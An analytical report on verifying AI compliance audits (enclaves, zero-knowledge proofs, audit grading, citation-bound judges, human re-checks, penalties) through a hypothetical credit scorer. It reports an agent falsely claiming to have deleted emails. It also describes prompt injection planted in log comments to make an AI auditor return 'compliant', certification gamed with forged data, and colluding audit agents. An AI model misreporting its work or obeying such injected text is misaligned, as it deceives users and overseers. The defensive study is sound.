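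1. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs the key together with a hash of the software.
2. The provider and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with the approved version. The provider then encrypts its model, and the auditor its questions and scoring code, so that only the enclave can open them.
3. The enclave runs the test. The hardware signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, questions and code to the result, and the statement goes into a public log.
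4. When a customer later uses the service, an enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

The fourth step addresses the problem of a provider passing the audit and then switching models, which the query-based methods in the previous section couldn't solve. A bank that checks the statement knows that the audited scorer produced the score, but Halden could still send unsigned scores from another model to a customer that doesn't check. An enclave could also protect the auditor's model and prompt from Halden, even on Halden's computers, but it can't ensure that Halden's documentation or review logs are true.

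Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to run Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. To fit the model into memory, they stored each of its 8 billion parameters in only 4 bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. The table compares the enclave with ordinary processors and a graphics processor (GPU).

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
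|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the same four cores by about 10%, but it required a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. Most of the remaining overhead came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the four cores without an enclave. With the enclave, the model cost about 48 times as much to run as on the GPU and was about 110 times slower.

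Speed matters more than price for an audit. A single reading of Halden's 40,000-token file would cost about $2.30 at this rate, compared with 7,500 euros for a manual assessment, but it would take six hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with GPUs that support enclaves, though they didn't measure this. In 2025, such enclaves couldn't span several GPUs, which limited the size of the model. Halden's scorer is tiny and would run easily even on the slow set-up. None of the three tests involved a model judge reading compliance documents.

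Anyone who relies on the signature has to trust the hardware vendor, here Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on other vendors' enclaves that used information leaks, malicious interrupts and tampering with memory addresses. Running an audit on several vendors' hardware would let each party choose which signature to trust, but a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the model and the questions. An attestation also identifies the program but doesn't show that it works. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of the rules silently left unloaded. Attesting the package would not have revealed the fault, so the signed record also has to include the active configuration.

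### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, Halden can show that a calculation on its private model gave a certain result without revealing the model. It first commits to the model with a sealed fingerprint, as it did to its table of answers in the hidden-query audit. It then proves that

$$C(x, w) = y$$

where $w$ is the private model, $x$ the public list of applicants, $y$ the result (say, an approval gap of two points), and $C$ the agreed calculation. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, explain that software first has to rewrite $C$ as a long series of additions and multiplications. A neural network also contains steps that don't fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. For those, the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a fixed table.

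The auditor has to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not a chip manufacturer. If Halden also proves that the committed model produced each score it sends to the banks, it can't switch models unnoticed. As with enclaves, this secures the behaviour of the tested system but not the documentation or logs.

Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework that organises such proofs into a repeatable audit and applied it to financial risk models, which are close to Halden's business. They treat a proof as evidence for an auditor, who still decides whether the firm complies. An earlier system, ZkAudit, also covers training. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the provider commits to its training data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the data and model, such as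 a search for copyrighted material. ZkAudit has handled an image classifier and a recommendation model, both far smaller than a modern language model.

Producing the proofs is the slow part. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave approach. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite another method, Priveri, which they say needs substantially less computation per token than a full proof. It splits the computation among several parties and plants test inputs to catch deviations, and it took 22.1 seconds on Llama-2-7B. Proving every step of an auditor that reads eighty pages therefore looks impractical for now, but Halden's forty-input scorer is a much more realistic candidate.

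A provider can save money by proving only a random sample of its answers. In IMMACULATE, another system that Scaramuzza and colleagues describe, the provider commits to all its answers in a hash chain and supplies full proofs only for the sampled ones. With a 1% sample, the check would catch Halden about 95% of the time if it gave 300 false answers, but only about 10% of the time if it gave ten.

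A valid proof can also certify something that hardly matters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs about language model training, defines an accepted proof as showing the value of a stated measure for a model on given data. Such a proof doesn't establish how the model performs on other data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. Their simulated provider saw the audit data before committing to a model, then built training data that would make the model do well on the audit data and badly on anything else. The model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and under 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The provider had trained the model honestly on the forged data, so the cryptographic checks passed, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't detect the forgery.

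Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, some only because their descriptions suggested that they used public test data. They propose making the provider commit to its model before fresh test data is drawn. The data must be independent of the model and its training data, which rules out public benchmarks and questions the provider learned in an earlier audit. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave hides the questions from the provider, but an audit run in it would have the same problem if the auditor used a public benchmark.

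### Grading an audit by its weakest part

A regulator that receives a signed verdict still needs to know how much protection it offers. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on who conducts the audit, what underlying model and tools it runs on, and what evidence it uses.

| Grade | Who audits | Underlying model and tools | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model version, prompts, tools and hosting as the auditee | The agent's own account |
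| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from attested hardware or provable computation |

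The second column is there because related models tend to make the same mistakes. If the auditee won't disclose which model it uses, the audit can't score above 1 in that column. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, on the argument that someone who wants an undeserved pass will attack the weakest part. A regulator's auditor that uses the same model as the auditee and relies on the auditee's self-reports would therefore get 0.

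The example is an AI agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and flags anything suspicious. The example covers four faults under three audit arrangements. In the first, the agent reports on itself. In the second, an internal team uses another agent from the same model family to check the provider's logs. In the third, an outside firm uses another vendor's model, fixed matching rules and attested records.

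| Fault | Self-report (0, 0, 0) | Internal team (1, 0, 1) | Outside firm (2, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a supplier's note suppresses a warning | Missed | Perhaps caught, but the two agents' errors are linked | Perhaps caught, with nearly independent errors |
| Duplicate invoice with a new payee | Caught only if the agent notices | Perhaps caught, with linked errors | Caught by the fixed rules |
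| Operator rewrites the log afterwards | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The two agents secretly coordinate | No second agent | Missed | Shared vendor and tools removed |

The internal audit has a real audit team but gets the same overall grade as the self-report, 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander call this "an analytical case, not an empirical evaluation". The outcomes follow from how they define the arrangements, and nobody planted these faults in a working system.

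They also quantify the model, using detection and reporting rates they chose themselves. The results suggest that the overall grade can mislead. An internal team with scores of (1, 3, 3) gets a lower grade than an audit that scores 2 on everything, yet it catches and reports at least 51.6% of each fault, compared with 45.8% for the audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three scores. The percentages are worthless as forecasts because the rates are invented, but the three scores would be easy to report and hard to confuse with a general claim of independence.

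Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote the grades for AI agents, and say that a simple scorer advising a human needs only a conventional audit. The evidence column is still useful for Halden. Halden's uploaded review log would score 1 at best, however independent the auditor is. A witnessed log, which would require sending a hash to a bank every evening, would raise the score to 2. None of the four faults in the procurement example requires grade 3, but grade 3 becomes necessary if Halden might fabricate entries before they reach the log.

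### Verdicts that must cite the record

A model judge given genuine records could still ignore them and believe the documentation. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built an auditor that must cite the record for every finding. It checks whether AI agents report truthfully on tasks in simulated email, shopping and other applications. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted email queries and deleted nothing, then told the user it had deleted all eligible threads.

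The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first extracts the agent's claims and the events that bear on them. Each item must include an exact quotation and its place in the record, and ordinary program code rejects any item whose quotation doesn't appear at that place. The code also enforces the order of events, so the result of an action in turn 5 can't count as evidence of what the agent knew before turn 6. The order is needed to tell whether an agent misled the user about a failure it already knew of or made a mistake and learned of the failure only after its report.

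In a separate step, the judge sees only the extracted items and decides whether the agent deceived the user. To call a statement false, it has to cite both the statement and a contradictory event. The whole process runs three times, and at least two valid runs must agree. The judge found deception in 24.8% of the decided cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. It also found deception in 16.5% of the cases where its own model was the agent, so it didn't always clear that model, though it may still have been lenient. These rates are automated judgements. Doubtful cases get a flag for human review, but the flag doesn't mean that a person has reviewed the case.

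An auditor built this way couldn't pass Halden on oversight by quoting a policy. It would have to cite entries in the review log, where thousands of four-second approvals would contradict a claim of careful review. But the code only confirms that a quotation exists, not that it is typical or supports the conclusion. The judge could quote the three refusals that took longest to review out of 10,000, so the auditor still needs the average review time across the complete log.

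Genuine records can also contain manipulative text. If Halden's log has a field for reviewers' comments, someone could type an instruction to the auditor there, and the signature would authenticate it along with everything else. Quoting the log exactly would then pass the instruction on to the second step. Zhang and colleagues tell their judge to treat all such text as untrusted evidence, but similar warnings did little for older judges in the filtering experiments. The agents in their study weren't trying to fool the auditor, so the results don't show whether requiring citations helps against an attack. Giving the judge only the numerical fields would be safer, where the requirement being checked allows it.

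### False entries and missing records

None of these tools can verify that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Suppose Halden's review software runs in an enclave, measures how long each case stays open, and adds the time to a witnessed log. Reviewers could open a case, wait four minutes and click "approve" without reading anything. The log would contain valid signatures and accurate screen times, but it would not show that the cases had gone unread.

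Protected records do make such a story harder to maintain. If the log shows that a reviewer approved 400 refusals in a day at four minutes each, the work would have taken almost 27 hours, so some cases must have been open at the same time. The log might also show that reviewers overturned none of 10,000 refusals. Halden could fake plausible timings and overturn rates too, but it would have to plan ahead, because it couldn't change the records later.

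Many legal duties leave little for a machine to check. Paul and Nandy exclude the AI Act's requirements on quality management, the conformity-assessment procedure and registration, because these are organisational processes. They also assume that someone has already made the legal judgement of whether the system is high-risk. Even human oversight is only partly visible in a log. The log can show that Halden's reviewers never overturn the model, but someone has to ask them whether they lack the training, agree with the model, or fear that their manager will punish them for slowing things down.

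## Human re-checks and penalties: field experiments and legal analysis

Logs leave open some questions that only a person can settle, such as whether Halden's reviewers read the cases they approve. A regulator doesn't have the resources to use a person in every audit, but it can have people re-check a random share of verdicts and punish the firms that cheated. The best evidence on this approach comes from a field experiment on human auditors in India. The experiments on how well people catch wrong AI verdicts used court filings, teaching videos and patient messages, and none involved an auditee trying to manipulate the AI.

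### Auditors whom the audited firm doesn't pay

Highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit an environmental audit every year, and they choose and pay the auditor themselves. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that could cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

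Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
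- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The 29% is a share of all readings, including those from clean plants, so it understates how lenient the auditors were. The table converts the published estimates into a false-pass rate, assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

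| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of real violations that auditors passed | about 65% | about 14% |

Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. These firms could evidently measure pollution all along but had lacked a reason to report it.

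Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy. This suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator punished the largest violations far more severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer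 than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator acted on them.

### What carries over to AI auditors

A regulator could copy the first two rules fairly directly. It could approve AI auditors from several suppliers, draw one at random for each audit, and pay for it from a levy on all audited firms. Halden could no longer shop for a lenient auditor, and suppliers would have less to gain from offering one. The regulator could also tie a supplier's pay to the results of random re-checks.

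The bonus would work differently for AI auditors. Gujarat's auditors could find out the truth, and better incentives gave them a reason to report it. An AI auditor that accepts a polished but empty description of human oversight has missed the truth, and paying its supplier more won't change that verdict. The supplier might respond by testing and retraining the auditor, which could help with the next case. Random assignment also doesn't protect against padding that fools most of the auditors in the pool.

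A re-check of an AI verdict has to gather new evidence, as the engineering colleges did when they took fresh samples. Rerunning the same model on the same file would expose a supplier or firm that had altered the auditor, but would usually repeat an error caused by the file. For Halden, new evidence could come from an unannounced visit to watch reviewers handle refusals, or from test applicants sent through a bank. Surprise also matters, because those being audited can prepare for a check they expect. Plants in Gujarat knew their audit dates and could run their pollution controls properly for the day, and Halden could likewise behave better during a test it recognises.

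Back-checks are also simpler when the law sets a numerical standard. Two competent people can honestly disagree about whether Halden's oversight is adequate, so paying suppliers a bonus for agreeing with the re-checkers could reward them for imitating the re-checkers' opinions. It would be safer to base the bonus on factual findings, such as how long reviewers spend on a case.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the gross cost of the new rules at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effects could fade over time, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

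### How often people catch a wrong AI verdict

Re-checks only work if reviewers notice errors. The task most like a compliance review comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where staff attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking whether debt collectors' filings meet the legal requirements for a judgment against someone who hasn't responded. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

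In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review default judgment cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Some students saw recommendations from an AI assistant built on GPT-4.1, which supported each one with quotes from the filings. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the unaided ones and 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

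A regulator would care most about the defective filings. Students with the assistant rejected 9 of the 11 cases with the most serious defects (82%), only one more than unaided students (73%). They caught 17 of the 18 requests for too much money, while unaided students caught 11. Each group missed three of the six failures to prove who had owned the debt.

The quotations probably helped because students could check them quickly. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which verifiable evidence reduced over-reliance on AI, while explanations of the AI's reasoning increased it. In an audit, though, Halden writes the documents being quoted, so the re-checker also needs records from another source. The software in this study also marked a requirement as satisfied if a student hadn't finished it in ten minutes. A compliance system should leave such requirements undecided, or a firm could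 benefit from submitting a file too long to review.

People did worse when researchers planted the errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to review an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, after replacing some of the scores with wrong ones. The experts caught 44% of the wrong scores and doubted 10% of the correct ones. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous, which are equivalent to a false pass. They noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of scores that were two points off on a five-point scale and 55% of those that were four points off.

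These conditions were fairly favourable because the experts knew that the AI could be wrong, could verify every planted error from the video, and had scored each video themselves before seeing the AI's score. Scoring first may have protected their judgement. When they revised a rating after seeing a planted score, they moved towards the wrong score only 17% of the time. No comparison group saw the AI's score first, so this effect is untested, but a regulator could easily have its re-checkers record their own verdict before they see the auditor's.

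*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an even lower figure from medicine. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and missed omissions at about the same rate. Omissions are relevant to Halden because its documentation could leave out how long its reviews take. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging AI output, also concludes that it is hard to help reviewers when the AI is usually right.

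If a second AI does the re-checks, giving it the first auditor's full reasoning could produce more false fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyses 4,551 judgements by AI overseers on compliance tasks in which the evidence against a wrong answer was always visible. When the work came with an elaborate record of the procedure behind it, the overseers didn't miss more errors, but some confidently rejected correct work.

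Random re-checks of AI verdicts are already feasible on a small scale. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a neuroimaging tool whose developers re-examined a random 20% of their AI judges' verdicts by hand. They agreed with 261 of 272, and the other 11 were small differences of degree. Nobody had tried to fool these judges, so the high agreement doesn't show that the same procedure would detect cheating.

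### How many re-checks, and how large a penalty

Suppose 2% of all passes come from manipulated files. If a regulator re-checks 100 passes at random, the probability that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 86.7\%$$

Reviewers may miss manipulation in the files they examine. If they catch 60% of manipulated files, and 2% of files are manipulated, the probability of finding at least one in a sample of 100 falls to $1 - (1 - 0.02 \times 0.6)^{100}$, or about 70%. At the 44% detection rate that Dong and colleagues measured, it is about 59%. With their 10% false-alarm rate, reviewers would also wrongly flag about ten of the 98 honest files, while catching only about one manipulated file on average. A reviewer's suspicion should therefore lead to a closer investigation before anyone imposes a fine.

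A sample of 100 is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether manipulation is happening. It does little to deter an individual firm, which cares about its own chance of being caught. Let $c$ be the share of files that the regulator re-checks, $r$ the share of manipulations that reviewers catch, $G$ the firm's gain from an undeserved pass and $F$ the penalty. Cheating loses money on average only if

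$$c\,r\,F > G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad F > \frac{G}{c\,r}$$

If the regulator re-checks 5% of files and reviewers catch 60% of the manipulations in them, a company that cheats has a 3% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed about 33 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable on average. If an undeserved pass is worth 200,000 euros to Halden, the penalty must be nearly 6.7 million euros. If Halden also has to give back the gain when caught, about 32 times the gain is enough. The table shows the minimum penalty, as a multiple of the gain, for other rates.

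| Share of files re-checked | Reviewers catch 30% | Reviewers catch 44% | Reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67 | 45 | 33 |
| 20%, as in Gujarat | 17 | 11 | 8 |

More re-checks and better reviewers are probably more practical than enormous fines, since a small firm may go bankrupt before it pays 33 times what it gained. A regulator can also add targeted re-checks of files that a detector flagged or a panel disagreed on. The formula leaves out bad publicity and lost customers, which would deter some firms even if the fine were lower. It also assumes that firms know the odds of being caught, so the regulator should publish the re-check rate, as was done in Gujarat.

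### Legal credit for using an approved tool

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest three ways to reward firms that properly use an approved AI compliance tool. A regulator could inspect these firms less often or less invasively. In an enforcement action, the firms could be presumed to have complied while using the tool, unless the regulator proves otherwise. Or a statute could treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits. O'Keefe and Frazier compare the presumption to the AI Act's codes of practice, which some firms can already rely on to demonstrate compliance.

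Under O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal, firms that mislead or knowingly manipulate the tool would lose the protection, and regulators would need to be confident that proper use achieves the intended safety results. O'Keefe and Frazier also want competition among suppliers, and suggest that regulators might grant the credit only if several vendors offer a compliant tool.

A fooled auditor could do more damage under some rewards than others. Fewer inspections would directly weaken deterrence. If the regulator re-checked 2% of credited firms instead of 5%, the minimum penalty would rise from 33 to 83 times the gain. Conclusive evidence would be the riskiest option, because an applicant whom Halden had wrongly rejected might first have to prove that Halden deceived the tool, and only Halden and the tool's supplier have seen the file needed to prove it. A rebuttable presumption would make mistakes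 easier to correct, especially if the firm had to keep everything it submitted.

Losing the credit isn't much of a penalty by itself. A cheat that gets caught ends up where it would have been without the tool, and one that doesn't get caught keeps the benefit. A cheat would still gain on average at any detection rate below 100%, so the proposal needs a separate fine.

### Whether the law covers deceiving a private tool

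Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a firm faces a fine if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a national authority or an outside certification body. The maximum fine is 7.5 million euros or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. The EU has since amended the Act, so the current consolidated text may differ.

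The cap is low for a small firm. If Halden has a turnover of 10 million euros, the maximum fine is 100,000 euros, which at a 3% chance of detection deters only gains below about 3,000 euros. Halden could also be fined for the breach it hid, in its case up to 3% of turnover. If an authority imposed both fines in full, they would deter gains up to about 12,000 euros.

The fine for misleading information also depends on who receives the information. If Halden runs the auditor itself, or uploads its file to a tool that a bank has chosen, no authority has requested anything, so deceiving the tool seems to fall outside this provision. This gap matters especially for credit scoring, because outside certification bodies have no role there. Halden could become liable later if an authority asked for evidence and Halden replied with a report it knew to be wrong. A bank that relied on the report might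 also have a claim under ordinary contract or fraud law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, depends less on who receives a false statement. It prohibits large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The law covers only developers of the most advanced models, so it would not apply to a credit scorer, but a legislature could write a similar rule for statements to approved compliance tools.

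Prompt injection raises a further problem because an instruction to return "compliant" isn't obviously a false statement, and a file containing one could still be accurate in every detail. O'Keefe and Frazier's wording covers manipulation, but their example is a firm that causes the tool to "falsely deem the firm to be compliant". That example leaves out failed attempts and attempts by firms that do comply. A rule against the attempt itself, like ICML's rule on hidden prompts, would cover both.

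### Limits on resubmission

A firm that can resubmit without limit can keep rewriting its file until it passes. Suppose again that a judge wrongly passes 5% of the drafts of a non-compliant file and wrongly fails 3% of the drafts of a compliant one, and that the errors are independent. The table shows what happens if a firm can stop as soon as one draft passes.

| Attempts allowed | Non-compliant firm passes | Compliant firm fails every time |
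|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 64% | close to 0 |

One resubmission helps honest firms a great deal, but almost all of that benefit is gone by the third attempt. In practice, drafts of the same file share faults, so extra attempts would probably help both kinds of firm less than this. A regulator could allow one resubmission without new evidence and require new evidence for any further attempt. A change to Halden's review procedure would count as new evidence, but a better-worded description of four-second reviews wouldn't.

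A limit does little if Halden can practise on its own copy of the auditor. O'Keefe and Frazier's sample clause would require a compliance tool to be generally available to regulated firms for at most $10,000 per evaluation, so twenty attempts would cost no more than $200,000. They also imagine regulators' AI systems answering firms' requests for guidance almost instantly. No human would read the business information unless a dispute made it relevant. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also let a firm test many wordings unnoticed. The service should at least record how often a firm asks about the same requirement and let a person review unusual patterns.

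### Secrecy and the right to contest a verdict

Keeping the auditor's exact model and prompt secret makes it harder to rehearse attacks, though it doesn't stop attacks developed on another model. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from testing the model for weaknesses and makes it easier for a supplier to hide a lenient one. A firm that is wrongly failed may not be able to tell why.

Existing tools already explain too little. Tao and colleagues gave five of the twelve public AI Act checkers the lowest rating for disclosing how they reach a result, and the reports from three of the eight questionnaires contained no legal justification. They warn that this may affect users' trust. A user who sees only a "high-risk" result can't tell whether the tool misapplied the law or the user misunderstood a question.

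A regulator can disclose some parts of an AI audit and keep others confidential. It could publish the legal criteria, the evidence it requires and the rule for combining results, and give each firm the reasons for its verdict with quotations from the firm's own file. It could keep the model version, the exact prompt and the test applicants confidential, but let independent testers and courts examine them. The lists of example phrases that some AI judges use should probably also stay confidential, because a firm can copy the phrases into its file.

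Appeals need care because only firms that failed will use them. In the first section's example without manipulation, the auditor correctly failed 190 firms and wrongly failed 24. Suppose all 214 appeal, and reviewers overturn 80% of the false fails but also 10% of the correct ones. They would pass about 19 compliant firms and about 19 that don't comply, nearly tripling false passes from 10 to 29. Reviewers could avoid some of these errors by deciding appeals on evidence from the source, such as logs that a bank also holds, rather than on a better-argued version of the same file. The random re-checks should include passes won on appeal.
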